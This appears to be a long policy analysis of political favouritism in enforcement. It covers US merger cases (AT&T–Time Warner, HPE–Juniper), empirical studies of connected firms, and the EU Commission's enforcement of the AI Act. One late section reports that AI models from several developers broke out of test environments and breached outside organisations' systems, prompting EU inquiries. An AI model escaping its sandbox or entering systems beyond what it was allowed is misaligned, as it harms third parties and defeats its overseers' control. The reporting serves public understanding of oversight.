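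AT&T mainly distributed television and Time Warner made it, so their merger was "vertical", between companies at different stages of the same business. The government challenges vertical mergers less often than mergers of direct rivals. AT&T argued that officials were enforcing the law selectively because Trump objected to CNN's political speech. The Justice Department maintained that its Antitrust Division alone had decided to sue, according to Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group.

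To support its argument, AT&T asked for logs listing communications about the merger, but not their contents. The government produced one log, of written messages between the White House and the Antitrust Division, and it apparently showed nothing improper. AT&T then asked for the Attorney General's written exchanges with the White House, any messages in which his office passed the White House's views to the division, and a list of conversations between the White House and the division. A president who wanted a lawsuit could have used any of these routes without leaving evidence in the first log. BloombergQuint's *AT&T Can't Get Evidence of White House Sway on Merger Suit* (2018) notes that the logs might have further helped the company at trial.

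Judge Richard Leon refused the request in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2018). He held AT&T to the *Armstrong* standard for criminal defendants, which requires some evidence of both unequal treatment and improper motive. AT&T cited only one specific comparable deal, Comcast's 2011 acquisition of NBC Universal, which the government had allowed on conditions. Leon replied that the government had sued over that deal too before settling, and that the communications regulator had been overseeing it. He found it "difficult to even conceptualize" a selective enforcement claim in merger law, because each deal's effect depends on its own industry, size and structure.

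Because AT&T had failed to show unequal treatment, Leon did not examine the government's motive for suing, though both sides had submitted sworn evidence on it. In June 2018, after a trial, he ruled that the government had not proved the merger would harm competition. An appeals court upheld his decision in February 2019, which left no court with a reason to examine the motive.

The government's defeat does not prove that its reasons were a pretext, because honest agencies also lose cases, especially unusual ones. The lack of incriminating messages in the log does not clear the administration either, since Trump had publicly said what he wanted and an official eager to please him would not have needed a private message.

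An AI developer in AT&T's position might do better with a retaliation claim, which does not require a comparator.

A possible comparison came eight years later, in 2026, when Trump's Justice Department cleared Paramount's $81 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which by then owned CNN. Paramount is run by David Ellison, whose father, Larry, is the Trump ally whose company Oracle bought into TikTok. Paramount and Warner are rival film studios, and mergers of rivals usually raise more concern than vertical ones. Twelve states sued, and a judge approved their settlement on September 30, as Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Judge approves Paramount's settlement with states over Warner buyout*. The contrast is weak evidence of favouritism, though it looks suspicious that the same president's officials fought one buyer of CNN and cleared another whose family he liked. The two deals affected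 different markets, and the department had become more lenient about mergers generally.

### How Hewlett Packard Enterprise got its settlement

AT&T's lawyers never saw the files they wanted, but a group of states obtained many files in a later case, which concerned Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). HPE, which sells computing and networking equipment, agreed in January 2024 to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organisations. Together with Cisco, the largest, they held over 70 per cent of that market. The Justice Department sued to block the purchase in January 2025.

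The government's published merger guidelines included a numerical test for such cases. Officials square each company's percentage share of the market and add the squares. They presume a merger is illegal if it raises the total by more than 100 points in a market where the total is at least 1,800. Combining two companies raises the total by twice the product of their shares, so with HPE at about 16 per cent and Juniper at nearly 11, the increase was around 340. Experts put the total after the merger at 3,364 or 3,874. The guidelines do not bind judges, but they are far more precise than anything the government has published about dangerous AI models.

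Most of what followed is known from the states' evidence, which Judge Casey Pitts of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in his *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026). He noted that neither the government nor HPE seriously contested the states' account.

HPE hired three well-connected men to lobby for the deal. William Levi had helped the incoming administration find candidates to run the Justice Department. Mike Davis was a longtime friend of Gail Slater, whom Trump appointed to lead the Antitrust Division. Davis had at first welcomed the lawsuit, posting "3 into 2? You must sue." Arthur Schwartz reportedly had ties to Vice President JD Vance and the CIA director.

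HPE offered to license some of Juniper's AI software for managing networks to a competitor. It also offered an "Invest in America" plan to spend more than $70 billion over five years, which was unrelated to competition in wireless networks. On April 30 its representatives met Omeed Assefi, one of Slater's deputies, at a private club in Washington, and HPE's chief operating officer left believing that they had a deal.

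Other officials in the division disagreed. They told HPE that a licence was inadequate and that it would have to sell Juniper's wireless business, which HPE refused to do. According to Roger Alford, Slater's principal deputy, she told him that Davis had threatened to destroy her job if she did not approve the settlement. Alford's account is second-hand and the department later fired him, but he gave it under oath. On June 5, after a meeting with HPE, Alford shook each participant's hand and told each one, "No more lobbyists."

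HPE then appealed to officials above the division. Levi and an HPE executive met Chad Mizelle, the department's chief of staff, on June 18. Mizelle passed the negotiations to Stanley Woodward, the acting Associate Attorney General, and the two sides filed a settlement on June 27, less than two weeks before the trial. HPE agreed to license the software and to sell Instant On, a business aimed mainly at smaller customers. By one estimate, Instant On had 0.1 per cent of the market in dispute. The final settlement left out the investment plan, and HPE told the court there was no side deal.

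HPE sent the department a draft of the government's public explanation of why the settlement was good for competition. William Rinner, another senior official in the division, testified that the department's only significant change was to remove a promise about prices.

In July the department fired Alford and Rinner for "insubordination". Alford testified that he was later told the firing was punishment for objecting to the settlement. Slater left in February 2026.

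### What a judge could do about it

Congress passed the Tunney Act in 1974 because of an earlier antitrust settlement that seemed to have been bought. President Nixon's Justice Department had let the conglomerate ITT keep an insurance company, and critics alleged that ITT had offered to help pay for the 1972 Republican convention. The Act requires the government to publish any such settlement it proposes, explain it, describe the alternatives it considered and answer public comments. The company must disclose its contacts with federal officials about the settlement, except those its lawyers in the case had alone with the Justice Department. A judge must then decide whether the settlement is in the public interest.

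Twelve states and the District of Columbia asked to join the case in October 2025. Pitts let them join, question witnesses and demand documents about how the department reached its decision, so far as that affected whether the settlement was adequate. At a hearing in March 2026, a government lawyer told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the states' challenge was "a political diversion". That is harder to believe because the challenge's main witness, Alford, calls himself a conservative and served in the Justice Department under Trump in both terms.

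The states showed that both sides had broken the disclosure rules. HPE had left out Schwartz's conversations with Mizelle and Woodward, as well as meetings with the CIA's deputy director and a senior defence official. The government had claimed that its only alternative was a full trial, though it had proposed a much larger sale of assets.

Pitts approved the settlement anyway on August 12, 2026. He held that the states had repaired the damage from the missing disclosures by uncovering the facts themselves. He also concluded that the Act did not let him reject a settlement solely because of how the parties had reached it. He had to compare its effect on competition with what would happen if he refused, and the government could then have dropped the lawsuit, leaving HPE with no conditions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement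 in Response to Court Approval* that the court had approved the deal "under duress". Pitts used milder language, calling the risk of dismissal crucial.

The delay also helped HPE. In January 2026 Pitts had declined to make the companies stop combining their operations, partly because they had already done much of it, according to a timeline by Applied Antitrust (2026). Almost fourteen months passed between the settlement and his ruling. Legal experts quoted in the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) wondered whether the law still had any practical effect. That goes a little far, because without it the public would probably never have learned that the department's leaders overrode their antitrust staff, although this exposure was the only penalty for breaking the disclosure rules.

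### Was it favouritism?

The department had respectable reasons to settle. The merged company would have had about 27 per cent of the market, below the 30 per cent at which courts generally presume a merger illegal, so the government might have lost. The department's staff may have recommended against suing in 2024. HPE argued that a stronger American competitor to Cisco would help national security, and intelligence officials reportedly supported it. Senior officials are entitled to overrule their staff, and a company that gets contradictory answers from a division may reasonably appeal to the division's superiors.

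None of this explains why HPE needed three lobbyists with friends in the administration, or why it concealed some of their meetings. Connections are a more plausible explanation than party politics, because Trump's own appointees were on both sides. In his testimony to Congress, *Corruption Takes Center Stage*, Alford (2026) calls this sort of leniency "selective non-prosecution" and ranks it just behind the prosecution of enemies as an abuse of power.

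The case lacks a comparison with companies that had no connected lobbyists. If those companies also got easy terms, HPE benefited from a generally business-friendly policy and received no special favour. Some observers saw Slater's departure as a victory for such a policy, as Hoffman (2026) wrote in *After DOJ antitrust firing, Trump's Washington is wide open for mergers*. In June 2025 the division's staff sent HPE a press release about another merger, in which the department had required a "substantial divestiture package". It would help to know whom that company had hired and whether anyone senior had reviewed the terms. Several Democratic lawmakers, including Warren and Klobuchar, have asked the department's inspector general to examine its merger decisions.

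States did more to counter a lenient settlement when they were already suing alongside the federal government. Alford describes how the Justice Department settled its monopoly case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, in March 2026. More than thirty states, led by officials of both parties, rejected the terms, continued the trial and won a unanimous jury verdict. In the HPE case, the states were commenting on a settlement to which they were not parties, though Pitts noted that they could still bring their own suit.

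### A thousand merger reviews

People can dispute the motive behind any single decision, so economists have tried to avoid this problem by comparing large numbers of them. Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao (2017), in *Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews*, studied 1,013 mergers of American public companies between 1998 and 2010. They asked whether companies fared better if their local legislators sat on the House or Senate judiciary committees, which oversee the antitrust agencies.

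They measured a company's political representation by adding up its legislators' years on these committees. The retailer Foot Locker, for example, scored 17 in 2007, because its senator had served on one committee for nine years and its representative on the other for eight. They then graded the outcome of each review from 1 to 4:

| Outcome | Mergers |
|---|---|
| 1. Early clearance, before the waiting period ended | 479 |
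| 2. Later clearance without conditions | 480 |
| 3. Clearance with conditions | 48 |
| 4. The government moved to block the merger | 6 |

Among the mergers most likely to harm competition, a one-standard-deviation increase in the seniority of the buyer's legislators was associated with a 12.1 per cent higher probability of early clearance and a review about 5.8 days shorter. Seniority had no significant effect among mergers that posed little threat to competition, where companies had less need of help.

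The results for companies being bought suggest that the legislators' influence followed the wishes of managers rather than the interests of voters. A takeover often eliminates jobs at the target company, so a legislator worried about voters should oppose it whether or not the managers want it. Yet among the riskier mergers, reviews took about 13 days longer when the target had senior representation and was resisting the takeover, and about 13 days less when it welcomed the deal.

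Companies with powerful legislators may differ from others in ways that also affect their mergers. Mehta and colleagues partly addressed this by studying departures from the judiciary committees. They selected 25 of 54 departures, those in which the legislator had moved to another committee, fallen ill or died, because these events were probably unrelated to local mergers. They compared 252 mergers in the affected places, in the two years before and after, with 190 similar mergers whose buyers had not lost a legislator. Outcomes worsened for companies that lost one, and the effect was clear when the departing member was senior. They also repeated the main analysis with ten other powerful committees in each chamber that had no authority over antitrust, and found no effect. If companies in politically important places made better deals, those committees should have seemed to help too.

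The design still has weaknesses. Across all 25 departures, the effect on outcomes met only a loose standard of statistical significance. The sample excludes mergers that companies abandoned during review, some perhaps after a private warning from officials. The government imposed conditions or moved to block the deal in only 54 cases, about 5 per cent, so much of the evidence concerns how quickly officials cleared mergers they were going to allow anyway. Early clearance is worth much less to a company than avoiding an order to sell a business.

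The published version, *The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2020), reaches the same general conclusion. It describes companies being favoured because they had the right legislator, of either party, and not because of their opinions.

### Friends of the president, and other agencies

In a newer study, Liu and Stanfield examined companies' ties to the president himself, using domestic mergers from 2000 to 2016, under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. They counted a company as connected if one of its directors had belonged to the same club, charity, university or workplace as the president at the same time. Connected buyers were 17 per cent less likely to face a challenge from regulators, and this advantage appeared under both presidents. Companies tied to the president's opponents in the primaries were 9 per cent more likely to be challenged, which suggests punishment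 as well as favour.

Liu and Stanfield found that well-connected companies were about 7.4 per cent more likely to attempt the kinds of deal that regulators tend to challenge. This contradicts the objection that these companies might propose safer mergers. Connections to antitrust officials helped only if the company also had a connection to the president.

They also used 13 close early primaries to separate the value of ties to a candidate from the value of ties to his party. When a candidate narrowly won, companies tied to him gained about 1 per cent in value compared with companies tied only to his party. That is good evidence that investors value the connection, but it does not show what regulators do. The merger figures compare connected companies with unconnected ones, and connected companies may also hire better lawyers, which could explain part of the difference. The size of the effect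 is also easy to exaggerate. If regulators would otherwise challenge 6 in every 100 mergers by connected companies, and the 17 per cent is a proportional reduction, they would challenge about 5 instead.

Research on other regulators is more mixed. Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, examined the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. Companies with long-term political connections through donations and lobbying were less likely to face enforcement, and paid lower penalties if they did. The association was stronger for donations to politicians who were well placed to put pressure on the SEC. This makes it less likely that donors were just better behaved, since good behaviour would protect a company whichever politician it supported. It does not rule out that companies with capable legal departments both avoid trouble and choose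 their recipients carefully.

Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, found that the SEC was more likely to review the financial reports of politically connected companies, raised more issues in those reviews, and assigned more senior staff to them. Heese and colleagues considered this inconsistent with the idea that the agency serves connected companies.

These findings can be reconciled if politics matters mostly at the later stages of a case. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* supports this explanation with evidence from the Clean Air Act. It uses close elections, where luck largely decides which companies have a connection to the winner, so connected and unconnected companies should otherwise be alike. The two groups emitted similar amounts of regulated pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency investigated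 them equally often, but connected companies faced less enforcement and lower penalties. Inspectors may therefore treat companies evenly while their superiors go easier on connected ones. This is roughly what happened with HPE, when the department's leaders settled the case while staff were preparing for trial. However, evidence from close elections cannot show how favours work for politicians in safe seats, who may have more influence.

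### Why nobody can run these tests on AI developers

All these methods need many companies, and frontier AI has only a handful. Suppose there are six developers, of which three criticise the administration and three support it, and officials penalise three of the six. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, and only one of them consists of all three critics. Even if officials deliberately penalised all three critics, the same result would occur by chance one time in 20, which barely meets the usual standard for statistical significance. Testing for bias in either direction would double that to one in 10. If officials penalised two critics and one supporter, the result would not be meaningful evidence of bias, because a random choice includes at least two critics half the time. Even without bias, a single order has an even chance of falling on a critic, as the one that took Anthropic's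 models offline in June 2026 did.

Waiting for more decisions would not help much, because even twenty orders would cover only the same six companies. Anthropic differs from its rivals in its models, safeguards and customers as well as its politics, and all those differences would be present each time. Researchers also couldn't find 25 suitable departures, or dozens of close elections that affected some developers and not others. These statistical methods may become useful for the many smaller businesses that use AI, if state regulators bring hundreds of similar cases against them. For frontier models, the evidence has to come from the records of individual decisions.

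The HPE case suggests which records are worth having. The most revealing were the staff's own dated proposals, because they showed what the experts wanted before the leadership intervened. For an AI model, the equivalent would be the testers' technical findings and recommendation, preserved separately from the final order. The next most revealing were records of meetings with lobbyists and officials. The Tunney Act covers contacts with the whole executive branch, which mattered because HPE had taken its case to the CIA and the Pentagon as well as the Justice Department. An AI developer would probably do the same.

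The Act applies only when the government has filed an antitrust suit and wants a judge to approve a settlement. The Commerce Department restored Anthropic's models after private negotiations, and no law required either side to disclose the alternatives they had discussed or who had lobbied for them. A similar disclosure rule for agreements about AI models would fill much of that gap. It would also need a penalty for omissions and someone outside the agency with the power to check the disclosures, as the states did in HPE's case.

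## The European Commission as enforcer of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets out how officials must proceed against an AI developer, which no US federal statute yet does. A developer facing a fine can see evidence, reply to it and appeal to a court. But for the most powerful models, the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies concerned are based. American officials accuse it of hounding those companies, while European critics say it goes easy on them to avoid tariffs.

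### A regulator inside a political body

National authorities oversee most AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. *Article 70*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires them to act "independently, impartially and without bias". Governments have been slow to set up this oversight. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's public list showed contact points for only 8 of the 27 member states (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*).

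Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the rule that the Commission must entrust this work to its AI Office. The Act defines the office as a "function" of the Commission, so it is not a separate agency. The independence clause for national authorities does not cover it.

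The office does have a more general duty to be impartial, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles everyone to impartial treatment by EU institutions. The treaties also forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and no national government can dismiss a commissioner. But national governments nominate the commissioners, who are mostly politicians. Commissioners also make major decisions together, so the trade commissioner has a say in whether to fine an American company.

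Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers and test their models, with access as deep as the developers' own employees have. It can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine developers that intentionally or negligently break the rules up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) ranks these powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI.

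Article 93 of the AI Act sets its vaguest criteria for its harshest measure, withdrawing a model from the market. Before the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" about large-scale harm. To have a model withdrawn, the Commission need only consider it "necessary and appropriate". EU law requires the measure to be proportionate, but a developer could not tell from the article what would lead the Commission to seek a withdrawal.

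### Guidelines and the code of practice

The Commission has published more detailed guidelines on developers' duties. According to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they are not legally binding but will guide enforcement. They still constrain the Commission somewhat, because the EU courts expect it to follow its own guidelines or explain why it has not.

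Developers can also sign a code of practice that describes how to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta refused. Christoph notes that under the guidelines, signatories can expect more trust from the Commission, while other companies can expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information.

Scrutinising companies more closely because they haven't signed the code is unequal treatment, but the Commission announced it beforehand and any company can avoid it by signing. There is also a practical reason for it, since officials know less about how non-signatories manage their risks. The danger is that officials might scrutinise a company more heavily because it criticised the code, as Meta did publicly when it refused to sign. They could reduce suspicion of such retaliation by asking every non-signatory the same questions.

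Much of the office's work happens before the formal safeguards apply. The European Commission says its first tool of choice is private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and that it may use its legal powers when these are not enough. Such talks can fix a problem faster than a lawsuit. But, as with the White House's review of new models, outsiders cannot see whether officials treat developers alike.

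### The right to reply and to see the file

The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a formal request for information to state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Before imposing a fine, the office must send the developer its preliminary findings. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the developer at least 21 days to answer in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It does not provide for an oral hearing or a hearing officer, the official who settles procedural disputes in the Commission's competition cases.

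Companies facing other measures, such as the withdrawal of a model, have rights borrowed from a law on product safety checks. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains that these rights apply where the AI Act has no more specific rule. The product safety law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), requires officials to state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the company how to challenge it, and normally give it at least 10 working days to respond beforehand. In an emergency, officials may act before hearing the company, but must then hear it as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

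The Commission can act about as fast as the US Commerce Department did against Anthropic in June. If waiting risks serious damage, it can order a model off the market on an initial finding that the developer broke the Act, without first opening a case. Unlike the Commerce Department, it would have to tell the developer exactly why. However, the same officials issue and review an emergency order, so their review is no substitute for a court.

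A developer can see the file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets the documents those findings mention, with trade secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers and experts can usually read the rest of the evidence unredacted. Neither the developer nor these advisers have a right to see the Commission's internal papers or its correspondence with national authorities.

That exclusion would shield most evidence of favouritism from disclosure. In the American cases about the census and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, internal emails and staff proposals showed how officials had reached their decisions. A note from the trade commissioner asking colleagues to delay a fine would be an internal paper. EU judges can order the Commission to produce such papers, but they do so only in exceptional cases and first require serious signs of wrongdoing. The US Supreme Court requires something similar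 before judges may examine officials' motives.

### Reasons and the courts

The EU courts can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 169*). Companies sue first in the General Court and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The courts can annul a decision solely because the Commission gave inadequate reasons for it.

Judges have the most power over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase. In 2022 the General Court cut a fine on Google over its Android phone software from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion. Judges can uphold or annul an order to withdraw a model, but they cannot rewrite it. On complicated technical questions they mostly look for obvious errors, so a developer would struggle to persuade them that its model was safer than officials believed.

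EU law's version of pretext is called misuse of powers. A court can annul a decision if objective evidence shows that officials took it mainly for a purpose other than the one they stated. Companies often allege this but seldom prove it. The EU courts also hold that a company that broke the law cannot defend itself by showing that officials unlawfully spared another company. If Alder and Birch had the same flaw, Alder could use Birch's lighter treatment to suggest an improper motive, but not as a defence in itself.

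The greatest weakness is time, as earlier cases under other EU laws show.

| Stage | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a case to imposing a fine | X, under the Digital Services Act, 2023–2025 | Nearly two years |
| Opening a case to imposing a fine | Google's advertising technology, under competition law, 2021–2025 | Just over four years |
| Fine to first court ruling | Google's Android software, 2018–2022 | About four years |
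| Fast-track court case | TikTok's owner ByteDance, over its status under the Digital Markets Act, 2023–2024 | Eight months |
| Request to suspend a decision meanwhile | ByteDance, same case | Under three months |

These periods are tolerable for a fine, because a company that wins gets its money back, but they would be far too long for a developer whose model the Commission had withdrawn. The developer could realistically hope only for a temporary suspension of the withdrawal. A judge can grant one within days in an extreme case, but the company must show serious and irreparable harm, and the courts rarely count lost income as such harm. They refused ByteDance's request for a suspension. In the United States, Judge Lin suspended the Pentagon's broad measures against Anthropic in 17 days.

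### The fine on X and the inquiry into Grok

The Commission has not yet fined anyone under the AI Act, so the best evidence of how it behaves comes from its enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms. On December 5, 2025, it imposed its first DSA fine, €120 million, on Elon Musk's social network X. It found that X had misled users by selling the blue tick that once marked verified accounts. It also faulted X for its public archive of advertisements and for obstructing researchers who wanted public data.

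Vice President JD Vance had complained a day earlier, when the fine was still a rumour, that the EU was punishing X "for not engaging in censorship". None of the three findings required X to remove a post, so that is a poor description of the decision. The investigation also covered illegal content and disinformation, which did raise questions about speech, but the Commission did not fine X over that part that day.

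On the same day, the Commission closed the part of its case against TikTok that concerned the app's advertising archive. TikTok had promised to repair the archive, and the Commission made the promise binding. An American critic could object that a Chinese-owned app escaped a fine for a similar fault. The Commission answers that TikTok offered a remedy. That distinction is legitimate, and it applied to only one of the three faults the Commission found at X.

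The strongest evidence for the American side is a letter that Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, sent to Musk in August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. Breton warned about harmful content and reminded Musk of the investigation. The Commission said neither its president nor the other commissioners had approved the letter. Breton resigned the next month, and another commissioner was in charge by the time of the fine. Still, an enforcer who mentions an open case just before a political interview gives the company good reason to think the two are connected.

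In January 2026 the Commission opened a new DSA case against X after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real women and of children. The Commission used the DSA because its powers over AI models had not yet taken effect. Musk's politics are a weak explanation of the case, since Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok over the images and regulators elsewhere were also investigating.

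### The Google decision and American retaliation

European critics' best evidence is a case about Google's advertising business. The Commission planned to announce a fine on September 1, 2025, a few weeks after agreeing a trade deal with the United States. Reuters reported that Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, objected. The United States had not yet made its promised cut to the tariff on European cars. The Commission announced the €2.95 billion fine on September 5.

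The four-day delay did little for Google, and nobody trying to protect the company would have chosen a fine that large. The larger concern is that a trade official could apparently hold up a finished competition decision for reasons unrelated to the evidence. If so, nothing in the procedure would have prevented a longer delay.

The Financial Times also reported in July 2025 that the Commission was putting off its decision on X until the trade talks became clearer. The Commission fined X about 17 months after sending its preliminary findings. The trade talks may explain part of that time, but the Commission also had reason to be careful because it was using a new law for the first time.

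The US government did put pressure on the EU. Trump responded to the Google fine by threatening a trade investigation that could lead to new tariffs. On December 16, 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several, including the French AI developer Mistral. A week later, the State Department barred Breton and four European campaigners from entering the United States, accusing them of promoting censorship.

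### Too hard or too soft on American companies

The American charge rests partly on the fact that most of the companies the Commission investigates under its digital laws are American, but so are most of the largest online platforms. Five of the seven companies that the Commission has subjected to the Digital Markets Act, its law on dominant platforms, are American. Christoph also lists DSA cases against TikTok and AliExpress, which are Chinese-owned. The same imbalance will appear under the AI Act whoever enforces it, because Mistral is the only European company usually mentioned alongside the leading American developers. A better test of favouritism would be whether the Commission gives Mistral the same questions and deadlines as those developers.

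The Commission kept acting after the threats, which is hard to reconcile with the European charge that it had surrendered. It opened the Grok case a month after the travel bans. In June 2026 it ordered Meta to let rival AI chatbots use WhatsApp for free until the Commission finished an investigation, as AFP's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reported. The order does not look like simple hostility to American companies either, since some of those rivals, including OpenAI, are American.

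Critics on both sides could still be partly right. The Commission may readily pursue American companies but time its decisions and set lower fines to limit the damage to trade. The fine on X was small for a law that allows fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover. Outsiders cannot tell whether that reflects how serious the breaches were or a wish to avoid a dispute, because the documents that would show this are internal.

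If the Commission spares a company from enforcement because the company's home government threatens tariffs, the company benefits from its connections, even if it never asked for help. Giving in to trade pressure is therefore a form of partisan favouritism, although the Commission may have no view of the company's politics. Such pressure could also favour some American companies over others, since a president who likes one developer and dislikes another may threaten tariffs to protect only the first.

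### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first big test of the AI Act concerns AI agents that broke out of test environments. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during testing its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered three other organisations' systems. In August the Commission used its new powers for the first time, asking leading developers about security and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the developers.

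On October 9 the European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control. The Commission chose the panel's 60 independent experts, who can also alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

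By November 25 each company had answered two requests for information. In the second, officials asked how many incidents had occurred, how many affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. A Commission spokesman refused to publish the number of incidents, according to the Taiwanese news report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026).

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open in December or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes the Commission's more cautious statement that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law.

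The main legal dispute is about an exemption for research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, said the Act clearly does not apply to those activities. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission will not police the testing itself, but can act once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that view, the Commission could act over Hugging Face, which has European customers. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks properly.

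Both readings are plausible. A company that tests a dangerous model inside a sealed laboratory is doing research, but the organisations it accidentally hacks are not taking part in that research. The Commission's August announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, warned in general terms that developers of the most advanced models must address risks including loss of control and cyber attacks. But the Commission had not said publicly that an escape during testing could lead to a fine. If it adopts that reading now, it should publish it and apply it to everyone.

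### Google and Meta as comparators

Two other developers have reported similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Neither Meta nor Google appears in the reports of planned proceedings.

This is not yet evidence of unequal treatment. Virkkunen said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, so Google and Meta may well have received them. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents first, and the breaches may have differed in severity or in their effect on European users. The Commission has not opened a case against any company, so it could still include the others.

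Meta, which has not signed the code, would be the hardest company to justify leaving out. Under the Commission's own guidelines, a developer that has not signed should expect closer questioning than one that has. If the Commission opened proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed, over a test-stage escape but did not even send Meta detailed questions about its own, it would contradict its published policy. Developers might also conclude that it is safer to say nothing about an incident. The AI Office could resolve much of this by publishing which companies it has questioned about such incidents and its criteria for opening a case.

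The AI Office may have to choose among cases simply because it has few staff. Of its 140 employees, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It was also adding an enforcement team of 38 around the time of Anthropic's disclosure. Limited staff would justify starting with two cases if the office chose them for the seriousness of the incidents and not for what Washington would tolerate. Trade considerations do not obviously favour either target, as OpenAI is on much better terms with the Trump administration than Anthropic is.

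Time is less of a concern with the planned cases than it would be with an order to withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a developer up to five years after a breach, and each formal step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. Commissioners serve five-year terms, so officials who shelve a case to please Washington cannot guarantee that their successors will leave it alone. The same rule also lets an unfriendly official keep a developer under threat of a fine for years.

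### Whether the EU needs a separate agency

The idea of moving enforcement out of the Commission is older than the AI Act. In the 1990s, Germany argued for an independent European cartel office because it thought politics affected the Commission's competition decisions. In June 2023, during the negotiations on the AI Act, the European Parliament voted for an independent AI Office with its own legal personality. The final law put the office inside the Commission instead.

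A separate agency would give the trade commissioner no say in enforcement decisions. Its staff would have no other policy to protect. An agency chief with a fixed term could fine a developer without asking the 27 commissioners, and could refuse calls from officials negotiating over car tariffs.

EU law makes it difficult but not impossible to move enforcement from the Commission to a separate agency. Since 1958 the Court of Justice has limited how much political discretion the EU's institutions may hand to outside bodies. In 2014 it nevertheless let the EU's financial markets agency ban certain trades in an emergency, because the law closely defined the power and courts could review its use. An AI agency would probably need tighter criteria for withdrawing a model than the AI Act's "necessary and appropriate", which would be an improvement in any case.

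The more serious objections to an independent agency are practical. The Commission proposed an anti-money-laundering authority in 2021, and it will not begin supervising banks directly until 2028. An AI agency on the same schedule would begin supervising companies in about 2033. National governments usually sit on agencies' boards, so they might press the agency to protect a domestic champion such as Mistral. The Commission can also withstand pressure from Washington better than a small agency could, because it can threaten tariffs of its own. If a foreign government retaliated against Europe for the agency's decision, the Commission would have to negotiate over a fine it had not imposed.

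The Commission could secure some of the benefit sooner. It could have the AI Office write a dated recommendation before the commissioners vote, and publish it with the decision, so that anyone could see whether they had overruled their experts. It could bar trade officials from taking part and record any contact with foreign governments about a case. A hearing officer could check that record without disclosing it to the company. If the scientific panel warned about a model, the office could be required to answer in writing within a month, even if it decided to do nothing. Politicians would still have the final vote, but any who delayed a case to help a tariff deal would have to do so on the record.

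## Safeguards in the bills before the US Congress

No federal statute specifies when American officials may stop a dangerous AI model, so in 2026 they acted against Anthropic under laws on exports and military procurement. Members of Congress have since proposed giving officials a specific power to stop models and setting rules for its use. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would require officials to persuade a judge before stopping a model. None of these proposals has become law.

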